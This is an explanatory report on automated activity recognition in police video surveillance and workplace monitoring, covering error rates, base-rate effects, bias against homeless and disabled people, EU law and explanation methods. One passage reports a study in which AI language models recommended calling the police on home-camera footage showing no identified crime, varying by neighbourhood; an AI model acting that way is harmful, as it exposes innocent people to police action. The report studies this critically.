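# Automated Human Activity Recognition in Policing and Workplaces: Duties to Explain and Rights to Contest

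## What is automated activity recognition, and who acts on its judgments?

Human activity recognition (HAR) is software that labels what a person is doing, such as hitting, falling, bending too far or standing idle. It also scores how closely the recording matches its examples of that activity. *Explainable Human Activity Recognition* (Kundu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews the field, and most of the systems it covers use data from wristbands, motion sensors or brain recordings for health care and smart homes. Police forces and employers apply the same idea to video and act on the labels. For example, an officer in a control room might send a patrol, or a plant manager might correct the way someone lifts a part.

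German police have tried automated activity recognition on city streets since 2018, starting in Mannheim and later in Hamburg. Berlin changed its police act in December 2025 to allow it, according to a report to the main committee of the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, the city's parliament. On 28 October 2026, Berlin police began using it with 30 cameras at Kottbusser Tor, a busy roundabout around an underground station. Schwarzbeck (2026) visited the site that week for *Kreisverkehr der Kontrolle*, an article in netzpolitik.org, a news site that campaigns for digital rights.

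### From video to alert

The software first finds the people in the picture. It then marks each person's joints, connects them with lines to form a skeleton, and converts the pose into numbers. *From Frames to Events* (2026), a paper on detecting unusual behaviour in video, describes a general shift from analysing people's appearance to analysing these skeletons, because poses depend less on lighting and background and reveal less about the person.

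The software then compares the movement with the examples its makers trained it on. *10.000 Filme für ein Hallelujah* (Kurz, 2026) reports that Mannheim's police have acted out about 2,000 scenes for the camera and want 10,000. According to *Für die Überwachungs-KI gibt es nie genug Gewalt* (Schwarzbeck, 2026), Berlin's software learns from AI-generated videos of violence and from data on the people under the cameras. Mannheim has a list of 15 kinds of behaviour that its software should tell apart. The list includes dancing, hugging and cycling because the software needs harmless examples to contrast with the violent ones. *Was man zum Verhaltensscanner in Berlin wissen sollte* (Schwarzbeck, 2026) explains that Berlin has no such list and that its software also uses the whole picture to estimate the context of a movement.

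The software sends an alert when the score for a label the user wants to detect, such as "fighting", passes a threshold. A person chooses that threshold, and a lower one catches more fights but also mistakes more hugs for fights.

Markus Müller works at SIRIOS, a centre of the Fraunhofer research organisation, and his team developed the Mannheim system. In June 2026 he told the interior committee of Berlin's parliament what happens when the system raises an alert (Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, *Wortprotokoll* [verbatim record], 2026). A window pops up on a screen, perhaps with a chime, and shows which camera to look at. A trained officer looks at the scene and either dismisses the alert or sends a patrol. Because the system also gives a position on the map, the patrol can arrive in a minute or two and check identity cards or search people. Berlin's police act forbids any official measure that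 the automated analysis triggers by itself, so an officer always decides whether to send a patrol.

Müller compared his system to a member of the public who calls the emergency number and leaves the police to decide what to do. This is a reasonable account of responsibility, but an operator can ask a caller what he saw and why he thought it was a fight. The officer at the screen has only the picture and the alert, and cannot question the system. Matthias Marx of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, added at the same hearing that people who review a machine's suggestion tend to believe it, an effect psychologists call automation bias.

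Face recognition, by contrast, compares a face with a list of known faces to establish who someone is. *How AI-Powered Police Forces Watch Your Every Move* (Lartey, 2025) describes how officers in New Orleans received live alerts on the whereabouts of people on wanted lists from about 200 cameras that residents and businesses had put up on private property. An identity card will often clear up a mistaken identification on the spot, but it can't clear up a mistake about what its holder was doing a minute ago. Berlin's police act rules out remote biometric identification, and the stick figures have no face or skin colour, though Schwarzbeck points out that the way a person moves is unique.

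### What police and employers use it for

The software at Kottbusser Tor is mainly meant to detect violence. heise online's *Surveillance in Berlin* reports that the police want it to detect hitting, kicking and people who have fallen. A fall may be the result of a fight or a medical emergency, and an alert about one can bring either a patrol or an ambulance.

Detecting intrusion is a simpler task, because a person in a railway tunnel is suspicious whatever they are doing. Berlin's transport operator BVG has 80 detection cameras in non-public areas such as tunnels and tracks at 16 stations, and plans to reach 23 stations by the end of 2026, according to The Berliner's *BVG Plans to Expand AI Surveillance Cameras*. The police have a similar project for public buildings, including the city hall. Kurz (2026), in *Was Verhaltensscanner erkennen sollen*, found its specification among files that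 hackers had taken from the Berlin administration. The system must raise an alarm when someone leaves an object larger than 30 centimetres for more than 30 seconds, or when fences or gates are damaged. Alarms for people who enter closed areas are listed as desirable but not required.

The tender for that same project calls for detection of "loitering or walking around for no reason" and of people who appear repeatedly, heise online reports. The police planned to start the system at the end of 2026, so the tender is evidence of what a police force wants to buy, but not yet evidence that any software can do it.

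In a related use of AI, French police were testing a system in October 2026 to anticipate crowd movements and prevent riots, according to *Contre les violences urbaines, la police française expérimente une IA* (Blanvillain, 2026). This goes beyond labelling what a person is doing now to forecasting what a group will do.

Carscoops' *Nissan's AI Cameras Now Watch How American Factory Workers Bend And Walk* (2026) describes a clear recent example from the workplace, Nissan's use of cameras to monitor assembly jobs at its car plant in Canton, Mississippi. The software tracks workers' joints and body angles and flags anyone who bends too far or holds an awkward position too long. It also compares each job with what Nissan calls the "golden cycle", an ideal version that sets the order of the parts, the movements and the time. Managers and engineers look into the flagged cases and may coach the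 worker, move her to other tasks or rebuild the workstation. Nissan says the system contributed to about $34 million in safety and health savings.

Nissan adopted the system for training and efficiency, and only later found that it could also help protect workers' backs. A worker who falls behind the golden cycle is close to what another employer would call idling. Workplace monitoring also extends beyond cameras. KESQ's *Your boss is watching you* (2026) describes Burger King's chatbot Patty, which runs in cashiers' headsets and tracks whether they say please and thank you.

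EU Regulation 2019/2144, on vehicle safety, requires new cars and lorries to warn drivers whose attention wanders and to keep the data inside the vehicle. An employer who fits a separate camera in the cab to detect phone use or eyes off the road can have the same kind of label sent to the office, so that a manager can act on it as well as the driver.

### Two cases and three judgments

Here are two invented cases. Both take place in an EU country.

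> **The Runner**
>
> A man runs across a station forecourt because his train leaves in two minutes. The software behind a police camera labels him as fleeing and alerts the control room, where the officer on duty sends a patrol. Two officers stop the man, check his identity card and search his bag. They find nothing and let him go. He has missed his train, and nobody has told him that software played any part.

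> A warehouse picker collects goods for customers' orders and sends them off on a conveyor. The conveyor jams, and she waits beside it for eleven minutes. Software analyzing video from a camera above her labels her as not working and sends her supervisor an alert. The supervisor does not ask about the conveyor, and the next day her employer gives her a written warning for idling.

Each of these people faces three separate judgments about what physically happened, what it means, and what consequence should follow.

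| Judgment | The Runner | The Picker | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical fact | He ran | She stood still | The recording |
| Meaning | He was fleeing | She was not working | A timetable, a ticket, a repair log, a witness |
| Consequence | Stop and search | Written warning | The law on police stops or on employment |

Neither the man nor the woman would dispute the physical fact, but other people would. Princeton researchers tested AI models on police body-camera footage, and in one case out of four the models could not identify basic details such as whether an officer had handcuffed someone or drawn a gun (Princeton Engineering, *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage*, 2026). In a crowded square, people block one another from the camera, and backlight and rain can obscure them too. Still, an error about a physical fact is usually the easiest to expose, because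 a second person can check the recording if someone has kept it.

Looking again helps much less in judging what behaviour means. Marx told the committee that the real task of behaviour analysis is to recognise meaning and intention, and that nobody has solved it. There is no sensor for aggression or criminal intent. Someone sprinting for a bus is very hard to tell from someone running away, and people waiting for a bus look much like people hanging about for no reason.

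His point extends even to software that places every joint correctly in every frame. The man who is late and a thief who crosses the same forecourt at the same speed would still produce the same stick figure. A better camera wouldn't separate them, because the difference, a ticket or a stolen phone, lies outside the picture. The picker's eleven minutes raise the same problem, since a woman waiting for a repair may stand exactly like one taking an unauthorised break.

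Context helps. Software that takes in the whole scene might learn that people often run when a train is about to leave, which would make "late" the likelier explanation for runners at stations in general. But that wouldn't show whether this man, who now has two officers in front of him, is late. A person watching the screen would have the same difficulty, but a patrol can ask him, and a supervisor can walk over to the conveyor.

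Müller responds by keeping interpretation out of the system as far as possible. He doubts that anyone can define an atypical movement. His team trains the system to detect hitting, kicking and choking because each has a characteristic motion, and he said it would not react to a man walking through a shopping street with a rifle at the ready. Such software would never flag the runner, but a system that met the wording of Berlin's tender might, since the tender includes people who walk around "for no reason".

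Even the narrow design involves some interpretation, however, because "choking" is a reading of a pair of arms around a neck. Philipp Knopp of Chemnitz University of Technology studied the Hamburg test of the system in 2025 and interviewed police officers there. They told his team about alerts for hugs mistaken for choking, for children kicking footballs, and for people lying on the ground, who on that square were mostly homeless. In each case the software identified the movement more or less correctly.

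An action based on a label can be wrong even when the label is correct. If the picker really had taken eleven minutes off, a written warning might still be too harsh. Conversely, a stop may be lawful even if the label behind it was false. The police have banned knives and other weapons at Kottbusser Tor, and Schwarzbeck notes that officers may check people there without any particular cause. A stop there might be lawful even if the person proved that he was only late.

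### Explanation, contestability and recourse

In this field, an explanation is an account of why the software gave a particular label to a particular recording. Some models have built-in explanations, produced by the same parts that produce the label. For other models, a separate method computes a post hoc explanation afterwards. Either kind can be more or less faithful, depending on how accurately it reflects what produced the label. Kundu and colleagues point out that raw signals relate only indirectly to the names people give to activities, a gap that any explanation has to bridge. Even a perfectly faithful explanation might show the runner that the speed of his legs raised his score, but not that he was running to catch a train.

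Contestability is the practical ability to challenge a judgment before someone who can change it. The runner is badly placed to do this. Schwarzbeck writes that people filmed at Kottbusser Tor never know whether the software has attributed an offence to them, and the signs announcing the system are only slightly larger than a sheet of A4 paper. The picker at least has a letter and a supervisor to talk to. By contrast, when the police wanted to test their cameras outside Berlin's parliament, members objected and the interior senator withdrew the site before the software had labelled anyone there.

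Recourse is the remedy a person gets from a successful challenge. The picker could have the warning removed from her file. The runner has already missed the train, but could still have a record corrected or deleted, obtain a finding that the stop was unlawful, or receive compensation.

Three EU laws bear on the two cases. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs most use of personal data outside criminal law enforcement. Its duties fall mainly on the controller, the body that decides why and how to use the data, which in the picker's case is her employer. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts solely automated decisions, meaning decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect that involve no meaningful human judgment. The runner's stop falls under the Law Enforcement Directive (Directive 2016/680), a separate data protection law for police and criminal justice. The AI Act (Regulation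 2024/1689) regulates AI systems and imposes duties on both the provider, who develops or supplies a system, and the deployer, who uses it. It sets special duties for high-risk systems, which are listed mainly in Annex III. In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation 2026/1744), postponed those special duties.

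## How often are these systems wrong outside the laboratory?

Detailed figures exist for France, which tried out automated video analysis in 2024 at the Olympic and Paralympic Games and at concerts, football matches and Christmas markets. A special law allowed the software to be used to detect eight kinds of event: abandoned objects, weapons, people or vehicles going the wrong way, intrusion into a closed area, a person on the ground after a fall, sudden crowd movements, overcrowding and fire. The Paris police, the Paris transport operator RATP, the national railway SNCF and the town of Cannes used it on about 800 cameras in total. The law also created an evaluation committee (Comité d'évaluation), chaired by Christian Vigouroux, which reported its findings in *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025).

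Most of the eight events on the French list concern where people are or how many there are, which is easier to judge than whether two people are hitting or hugging each other. Fighting is not on the list. A person who has fallen is the only event on it that is also among the main aims at Kottbusser Tor.

### The French results, event by event

The table shows how many alerts were false, meaning the event had not happened. A dash means the operator gave no count.

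| Event | RATP, Olympics | SNCF, six events in 2024 | Paris police, Paralympics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 324 of 1,546 (21%) | 233 of 893 (26%) | – |
| Overcrowding | 41 of 346 (12%) | 0 of 28 | 42 of 401 (10%) |
| Wrong direction | – | – | 0 of 21 |
| Abandoned object | 151 of 193 (78%) | 423 of 629 (67%) | – |
| Sudden crowd movement | no alerts | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Fire | – | – | 3 of 7 |

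The operators did the counting themselves, each by its own method, and the Comité d'évaluation warns that camera positions and settings affected the results. Still, RATP and SNCF had similar results. The software detected fairly well when somebody had crossed a line or a platform was full, but it was bad at recognising whether a bag had an owner. It could miss an owner who was out of shot, sitting down or wearing clothes the same colour as the floor, and it could classify an abandoned suitcase as attended because a stranger had stopped beside it.

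An alert can also be correct but useless. During the Olympics, SNCF received 270 alerts about abandoned objects, of which 168 were false, mostly because the software had flagged station furniture. Of the 102 correct alerts, 81 concerned cleaning equipment, and SNCF considered the other 21 relevant. RATP's staff found only 14 of their 2,085 Olympic alerts worth passing to the command post, although three quarters of the 2,085 were technically correct. Many such alerts concern people who are allowed to be where they are, such as a maintenance worker on the track.

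SNCF staff judged 357 of the 1,012 alerts they dealt with to be relevant, or 35%, according to *Bilan de la mise en œuvre de la loi*, a report for the French Senate (Dumont and de La Gontrie, 2025). The rate was 57% for intrusion and 10% for abandoned objects. SNCF's overall rate is much higher than RATP's, but the two aren't directly comparable because RATP counted the alerts that needed following up.

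According to Dumont and de La Gontrie, fall detection did not produce a single correct alert for either the Paris police or Cannes. The Paris police tested it while setting up their cameras and dropped it before going live, because the software mistook any object of roughly human size for a person. In Cannes, it labelled the pavement as a person on the ground. Even when the software did detect a person, it couldn't distinguish someone who had fallen from someone who had chosen to lie down. Fire detection made similar errors with headlights, illuminated signs and fountains at sunset. These results cover two products as they stood in 2024. Berlin's software is newer and comes from another supplier, so the French results don't show how well it detects falls, but they are a reason to ask Berlin for its figures.

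Only Cannes tested weapon detection. At the film festival in May, the software raised alerts for outstretched arms and for a person scratching their nose, and it missed guns that police officers wore close to the body. Across all event types, the festival produced 37,194 alarms. Officers were able to deal with 25,639 of them, and none led to anyone going to the scene. Before the Christmas market, the town chose lower, better-placed cameras and raised the alert threshold. The software then detected patrolling soldiers' rifles, along with toy pistols. Officers went out in response to only one alert, for a blunt katana won at a fairground stall.

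Very few alerts anywhere led to action on the ground. SNCF counted seven interventions and the Paris police one, on a wooded island near the rowing events that had no permanent patrol. This is weak evidence against the software, because the 30,000 officers on duty in Paris on an average day of the Olympics would have noticed most things anyway. Dumont and de La Gontrie conclude that the results are too limited to justify either keeping the technology or abandoning it. All four users wanted to keep using it.

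The table also leaves out events that the software missed. To find those, someone has to watch the same footage and note what should have caused an alert, which the operators hardly ever did. SNCF compared its incident log with its alerts and found no relevant incident for the cameras and periods concerned. On 30 July there was dangerous crowding at the Gare de Lyon, but none of the cameras set up to detect crowding had a view of it. The Comité d'évaluation had wanted staff to test the software by leaving bags unattended and walking into closed areas, but nobody ran such tests in the operational phase. The operators had also set some thresholds so high that an alert was unlikely. RATP's threshold for crowd movements required such speed that it received no crowd-movement alerts during the Games.

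Two of the committee's smaller findings matter to anyone who wants to contest an alert. First, the software showed operators which type of event it had detected but not where it was in the picture. Location marking was available only for setting up the cameras. RATP would have liked it in daily use, while SNCF preferred its staff to look at the scene without a hint. Second, when an alert was followed by SNCF reporting a person for entering a railway tunnel, the official report named the operator who saw the offence on screen but left out the software, on the grounds that a human had made the observation. Someone reading that report could not tell that an algorithm had detected the event first.

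### Violence: Mannheim, Hamburg and London

Mannheim's long-running pilot has produced no figures that an outsider could check. In answer to a parliamentary question in December 2023, the state's interior ministry said that the project used the system's alarms only to develop the software further and kept no standard log of them, so it was impossible to work out how many concerned something of interest to the police (Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Projekt „Intelligente Videoüberwachung“ in Mannheim kurz vor dem Abschluss* (2023)). The ministry also called the system's results very reliable and robust, but without a log it is hard to see what that judgment rested on. It promised an evaluation with scientific participation for early 2027.

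*10.000 Filme für ein Hallelujah* reports the only figure the police have offered, a daily error rate "in the lower double-digit range" that they once said they wanted to improve on. Kurz takes this to mean that 10 or 20% of alerts were false. If so, Mannheim's software was better at recognising violence than the French software was at recognising intruders, which would be remarkable. But it is unclear what the percentage would be a percentage of, or whether the figure is a percentage at all. It could also mean a dozen or more false alarms a day. When Kurz's outlet asked in 2026 how many alarms there had been in the previous year, and how well the software coped with obstructed views and changing light, the police did not answer. By then the software was analysing footage from 59 cameras, up from the 46 reported ten months earlier in *Hier wird die Überwachung getestet, die so viele Städte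 wollen* (Schwarzbeck, 2025).

Anecdotes suggest that early versions of the Mannheim system did badly. Müller, its developer, told a reporter that officers at first switched it off because it flagged so many movements (AlgorithmWatch's *In Mannheim, an automated system reports hugs to the police*). Later it flagged hugs as strangling. Müller did not think this was necessarily a problem, since a stranger may hug someone from behind against their will, and an officer should check. His point about unwanted hugs is fair, but it makes the system nearly impossible to prove wrong, because almost any contact between two people could turn out to be unwanted.

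Hamburg's first trial, in 2023, tested whether models trained in Mannheim would work in a new place without further training. The police connected the models to four cameras on a square called Hansaplatz, and the operational part lasted three months. Afterwards the city's interior authority reported eleven incidents of interest to the police, according to *Police want to expand intelligent video surveillance*, a German Press Agency story reposted by Aussiedlerbote. In one of them a person apparently kicked another in the head, and although the square was busy, nobody had called the police. That incident is the strongest evidence that such a system can help someone. But the story doesn't give the number of false alarms, so the eleven incidents might be most of the alerts or a tiny share of them, and the police evaluated the trial themselves. The interviews with officers about the 2025 test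 describe kinds of error, such as those involving hugs and footballs, but don't count them.

Transport for London tested AI surveillance at Willesden Green, an Underground station in north-west London, from October 2022 to September 2023. Burgess (2024) obtained documents about the trial through a freedom of information request and reported on them in WIRED's *London Underground Is Testing Real-Time AI Surveillance Tools to Spot Crime*. Eleven algorithms produced more than 44,000 alerts, of which 19,000 went to station staff in real time. Errors included flagging children who followed a parent through the ticket barrier as possible fare dodgers. There was too little training data to detect aggression directly, so the software raised an alert when somebody lifted their arms, on the theory that aggressive people often do, though people also lift their arms to wave, stretch or take a photograph.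 The number of alerts doesn't by itself give an error rate.

Employers' figures tend to be about money. Nissan's $34 million in savings may well be genuine, but it doesn't measure how many of the workers the cameras flagged had bent correctly.

### Why test scores don't carry over

Researchers publish accuracy scores for surveillance software, often using UCF-Crime, a test introduced in Sultani, Chen and Shah's *Real-world Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos* (2018). Half of its 1,900 surveillance videos show one of 13 kinds of crime or accident, such as fighting, robbery or a road collision. The usual score, the area under the curve (AUC), is the chance that the software rates a randomly chosen abnormal moment as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing would score 50%. The 2018 method scored about 75%. The method in Ye, Liu and He's *VERA* (2025), which puts questions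 to a vision-language model that takes in pictures and answers in words, scored almost 87%.

This is progress, but the score doesn't show how many alerts are right, which a police force or a flagged person would want to know. AUC averages over all possible thresholds, and a control room has to pick one. The share of alerts that are right also depends on how common incidents are. Half the videos in UCF-Crime show something wrong, whereas on an ordinary square something rarely is. A better model would raise the score, but the test would still contain far more incidents than a real square.

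Cameras also affect accuracy. The Comité d'évaluation found that results on real sites differed from those in the laboratory tests before the contract, and its report gives several reasons. Software learns from examples in which people appear at a certain size, so the same program performs differently on a camera that is further away. Operators tend to mount cameras high up to protect them from theft and vandalism, which reduces detail and changes the angle. Because the image is two-dimensional, the head and shoulders of a passenger standing safely on a platform may overlap the track, and the software then places him on it. In dense crowds, people block one another from view. At one site, branches in the wind, animals and insects all set off intrusion alerts.

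Conditions also change after a system has been tuned. The French teams adjusted their cameras in fine weather, and heavy rain at the start of the Olympics forced them to switch some off for a time. The software was much weaker at night. A knock or maintenance work could shift a camera, which then covered the wrong area until somebody set it up again. The software worked best in enclosed spaces such as corridors, which may be why station operators were happier with it than one would expect police monitoring an open square to be.

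Tuning reduces false alerts considerably. In the 23 days of SNCF's preparatory phase, 437 of 662 alerts (66%) were false. In the operational phase, the share was 42%, going by the counts in the table. The software did not learn during use, so the improvement came from people redrawing zones and adjusting thresholds for each camera. An accuracy figure from one site therefore partly reflects conditions at that site. Someone flagged by a newly connected camera can reasonably ask how the software performed on that camera, and an average over all cameras or a score on UCF-Crime does not answer that question well.

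### Ten fights among 100,000 people

Even a very accurate system gives mostly false alerts when the behaviour it looks for is rare. Suppose 100,000 people cross a square, ten of them fight, and the software judges each person once. If it detects 90% of the people who fight and wrongly flags 0.5% of those who don't, it will correctly flag nine people and wrongly flag about 500.

- People fighting: 90% of 10 gives 9 correct alerts.
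- People not fighting: 0.5% of 99,990 gives about 500 false alerts.
- Share of alerts that are correct: 9 out of 509, or 1.8%.

So the software is right about 99.5% of peaceful people, yet more than 98% of its alerts are wrong. A supplier might quote the first figure in good faith, but a person stopped by a patrol would care about the second.

Detecting more fights would barely raise the share of correct alerts, which would still be just under 2% if the software caught all ten. The false alarm rate matters far more, and it would have to fall from 0.5% to about 0.009%, or one peaceful person in 11,000, for half the alerts to be correct. The police can lower it by raising the threshold, but the software would then miss more fights.

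The example uses invented numbers, but such incidents are rare in practice too. In Mannheim, officers watching the screens in the ordinary way noticed 552 incidents of interest to the police in the first ten months of 2023 (Landtag von Baden-Württemberg). That is fewer than two a day, including drunk people and medical emergencies. The officers will have missed some, but if the true figure were around two a day, software that raised three false alarms a day would be wrong more often than right, even if it detected every incident. Rarity also helps to explain the results in the French table. People step over lines and fill platforms all the time, and an alert about something common is much more likely to be true.

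Suppose the officer reviewing the alerts dismisses 95% of the 500 false ones and none of the correct ones. She then sends nine patrols to fights and 25 to people who were not fighting. She must stay alert through hundreds of false alerts to do this, such as those set off by children kicking footballs. The Comité d'évaluation observed that too many false alerts make operators lose confidence in the software. Automation bias has the opposite effect, making operators too ready to trust it. Which effect is stronger in a given control room is an empirical question. Alerts may also go unreviewed, as the more than 11,000 unprocessed alarms at the Cannes festival suggest.

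Breaks are common in warehouse work, so a larger share of idling alerts may be correct. But the camera records the same few people all day. If the software judges each minute of an eight-hour shift separately and wrongly labels 0.5% of working minutes as idle, each picker will get two or three false alerts per shift on average. That adds up to several hundred a year, which a supervisor could mistake for a pattern of behaviour.

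### Who gets the false alerts

An average also doesn't show whom the errors affect. The French software regularly mistook people who were sitting or standing still, particularly homeless people, for abandoned objects (Comité d'évaluation). The committee rightly calls this more serious than the confusion with benches and bins. Hamburg's officers described a similar pattern. Neither source gives a rate, so we can't say how much more often this happens to a homeless person than to a commuter.

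*WheelPose* (Huang and colleagues, 2024) starts from the finding that pose-estimation software, which marks a person's joints, does poorly on wheelchair users because few of them appear in the training images. Adding computer-generated pictures of wheelchair users improved the results, so the gap comes at least partly from the choice of training images, which a buyer can ask about. If the joints are marked wrongly, everything the software infers from them is doubtful. People with an unusual gait or posture are most at risk from systems that compare movements with typical ones.

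The stick figure has no skin colour, which removes one source of discrimination when the software labels an activity. But the software must first find people in the full picture, and it may not find everyone equally well. The French observation about owners whose clothes matched the floor shows that contrast alone can determine whether the software detects a person.

Systems that analyse the whole scene can also be biased by the surroundings. In *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024) showed footage from home security cameras to then-current versions of GPT-4, Gemini and Claude, and asked whether a crime was taking place and whether to call the police. The models often recommended calling the police about videos in which they had identified no crime. The skin tone of the person in the video made no significant difference, but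 some models recommended the police less often for mostly white neighbourhoods, although nobody had told them where the footage came from. The models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently. Even so, a test that varies only the person's skin colour could miss this kind of bias.

Finally, even a system that was equally accurate for everybody would burden some people more than others. In the example above, a person who crosses the square once has a one in 200 chance of a false alert. Someone who lives on the square, and whom the software judges a hundred times a day, can expect one every other day. Some people do live on the square at Kottbusser Tor. Schwarzbeck's report from there includes a photograph of a man beside a row of mattresses. According to the caption, the software has to register him whenever he lies down.

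## How can a system explain the label it gave?

An error rate can't show whether a particular alert is wrong. To judge that, the officer at the screen or the person facing the patrol needs some account of what the software relied on. The systems in Mannheim and France provide little more than a camera to look at or a type of event. Researchers have developed fuller explanations, most of which use one of six methods.

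| Method | What a lay person gets | Built in or post hoc |
|---|---|---|
| Heat map | Coloured patches on the video, or coloured joints on the stick figure | Post hoc |
| Shapley values | A share of the score for each joint | Post hoc |
| Prototypes | A typical example that the recording resembles | Built in |
| Concept bottleneck | A short list of named observations, each with a weight | Built in |
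| Trajectory concepts | Typical movements, drawn as lines over the video | Built in |
| Written reasons | A few sentences of ordinary language | Either |

Kundu and colleagues find that post hoc methods dominate, because developers can apply them to a strong model they already have. The researchers consider built-in explanations more faithful but harder to transfer between datasets.

A faithful explanation reflects what actually produced the label, but it may not be convincing. Suppose the software flagged the runner mainly because of where he was in the forecourt, and the explanation highlighted his legs. People would accept that explanation even though it was false. A faithful explanation may look absurd because the software relied on something absurd, and a flagged person would most want that kind of explanation.

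Researchers test these methods mostly on clips of cooking, sport and household objects. The results show what the methods can do in principle, but they are not a reliable guide to how well the methods would work on footage from a mast-mounted camera in the rain.

### Heat maps

A heat map colours the parts of a video that counted most towards the label. Grad-CAM, a widely used method, computes one from the model's gradients in four steps:

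1. The video passes through the layers of the network. A late layer holds a set of grids, and each grid has high values wherever a certain pattern appears in the picture.
2. For a chosen label, such as "fleeing", the method calculates how much the score would rise if the value in a given cell rose slightly. This quantity is the gradient.
3. It averages the gradients over each grid, which gives that grid a weight.
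4. It multiplies each grid by its weight, adds the grids together, sets negative results to zero and lays the rest over the frame as colour.

When the software works on skeletons, the colour falls on joints instead of patches of the picture.

The map would probably mark the runner's legs in red, which he could have guessed. It would show where the evidence was but not what kind it was. *TraCE* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a football clip in which the colour covers both a player and the ball. The colour doesn't show whether the model relied on the kick, the path of the ball or something in the scene that doesn't move.

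The method in *Disentangling Where and When* (Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli, 2026) partly explains a label by computing two maps, one showing which places in a clip mattered and one showing which moments did. It looks for the smallest part of the clip that still yields the same label. It takes eight frames, blurs areas of the picture, and replaces some frames with copies of their neighbours to stop the movement, adjusting these changes over 500 rounds. In a clip the model had labelled "pour water", it kept two of the eight frames, both showing a hand working the tap above a pot.

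The method can also reveal that a model is right for a poor reason. For the label "wash", it kept fewer than one frame in eight on average, and the model remained about 90% confident. Apparently the model could recognise washing without seeing anyone move, perhaps from the look of a sink. Vasu and colleagues treat this as a suspicion that needs testing. A person accused of fighting would want to know if the model still gave the label "fighting" from a single still frame, because it might have recognised a crowd or a place rather than a blow.

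### Does the heat map match the model?

The most common test of faithfulness is deletion. The tester removes parts of the video in order of the importance the map gives them, starting with the most important, and records the model's confidence after each removal. If the map is faithful, confidence drops sharply early on. The score is the area under the resulting curve, which ranges from 0 to 1, and lower is better.

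On a large set of kitchen videos, Vasu and colleagues' map of important places scored 0.10, against 0.18 and 0.23 for two older methods (lower is better). For important moments, their method scored 0.21 and an older method scored 0.50. The model therefore depended much more on the frames their method picked out than on those the older method picked out.

The reverse test, insertion, starts from a blurred or blank picture and adds the important parts first. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a catalogue of explanation methods, states that confidence should then rise quickly. On the same kitchen videos, the new method's map of places scored 0.44, below the 0.57 of one older method. Vasu and colleagues respond with a proof that larger maps tend to score higher on insertion, and the older method's map covered 66% of the picture while theirs covered 10%. The point is fair, but they have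 an interest in making it because their method does better on the other test.

Both tests also share a weakness. The model was not trained on half-blurred frames, so its confidence may fall because the frame is unusual rather than because the evidence is gone. Vasu and colleagues blur areas instead of blacking them out to reduce this effect.

Another test erases what the model learned by replacing its weights with random numbers, then computes the map again. If the map hardly changes, it can't have shown what the model had learned. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, credits the idea to Adebayo and colleagues (2018). Two older heat-map methods, guided backpropagation and deconvolution, failed the test. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* adds that passing is necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass and still be useless in practice.

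Newer methods for still images also differ widely in how much their maps change when the model is scrambled. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) compared maps for 100 photographs and found that the areas highlighted for the trained and scrambled models overlapped by only about 4%. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), the maps that a method called SplitLRP produced before and after researchers scrambled the last three layers of the network had a similarity of about 0.99, where 1 means identical. The two results are not strictly comparable because the first study scrambled every layer. But a map that barely changes after scrambling probably traces the outlines of whatever is in the photograph. On a surveillance video, such a map would outline the runner whether or not there was any basis for flagging him.

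Heat maps for video can also indicate when an activity happened, but they can do so less accurately than a random guess. In *READ*, Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026) used instructional videos in which people had marked when each step, such as opening a bottle, began and ended. They checked whether the brightest moment of each map fell inside the marked step. For Layer-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, it did in 18 to 37% of clips, depending on the size of the model, compared with 44 to 52% for a randomly chosen moment. Their own method reached 53 to 59%, the best of the group but not far above guessing.

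A map that points outside the marked step might still be faithful, if the model relied on the wrong moment. But Trędowicz and colleagues have evidence that these maps can favour early frames regardless of what the video shows. In 300 clips from another dataset, Layer-CAM put its peak on the first frame 86.7% of the time, compared with about 6% expected by chance. It also favoured early frames in clips of pure visual noise, where nothing happens. The preference therefore comes from the order in which this type of model reads a video and from how the map accumulates scores along the way. Other types of model may not have the problem. The bias could matter a great deal for the runner, because the map might point to a frame from before he started to run.

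### Sharing the score among the joints

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among the players according to what each one contributed. In activity recognition the players are usually joints, and the winnings are the score for the label. The method works out how much the score changes when a joint joins a group of other joints, and averages this over all the groups it could join:

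> φᵢ = Σ ( s! × (M − s − 1)! / M! ) × ( v(S with i) − v(S) )

Here φᵢ is the share of joint i, M is the number of joints, S is a group of joints that leaves out i, s is the number of joints in S, and v is the model's score when given only the joints in S. The sum runs over every possible S. The fraction with the factorials gives equal weight to every order in which the joints could be added.

In an invented example with only two joints, a model gives a clip a score of 0.9 for "hitting". With both joints hidden the score is 0.1, with only the wrist visible it is 0.5, and with only the ankle visible it is 0.2. The wrist adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.7 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 0.55. The ankle adds 0.1 or 0.4, so its share is 0.25. Together the shares make 0.8, which is the rise from 0.1 to 0.9. A lay person can understand from this that the software labelled the clip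 as hitting and that most of the score came from the wrist.

A skeleton with 17 joints has 131,072 possible groups of joints, so in practice the software samples some of them. Hiding a joint is harder, because the model needs input for all 17 and somebody has to choose what replaces the hidden one. *MotionBench-XAI* (Papillon, Cornelis and Miolane, 2026) compared the usual replacements, which include zeros, the average position, a copy from another recording, and a generative model's estimate. Simple replacements can produce anatomically impossible movement, and the wrist's share of the credit for the label then depends partly on how the model responds to that movement.

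Papillon and colleagues built five artificial datasets for which they could calculate the correct shares, and found that the choice of players matters more than the filling. In data that imitates walking, they first divided the recording into time windows and measured how much each contributed. The results were nearly meaningless because every stretch of a regular walk looks like the next. With one method the error was 0.87, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match with the correct shares and 1 is no relation. When they divided the data by joint instead, the error fell to 0.22. Running is just as regular, so the runner should ask for shares by joint.

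Nobody knows the correct shares for real recordings, so testers use deletion instead. For recordings of people with Parkinson's disease walking, the best method depended on which of the two standard scores was used. Copying from another recording came first on one score, with 0.96 out of a possible 1, and the average position came first on the other.

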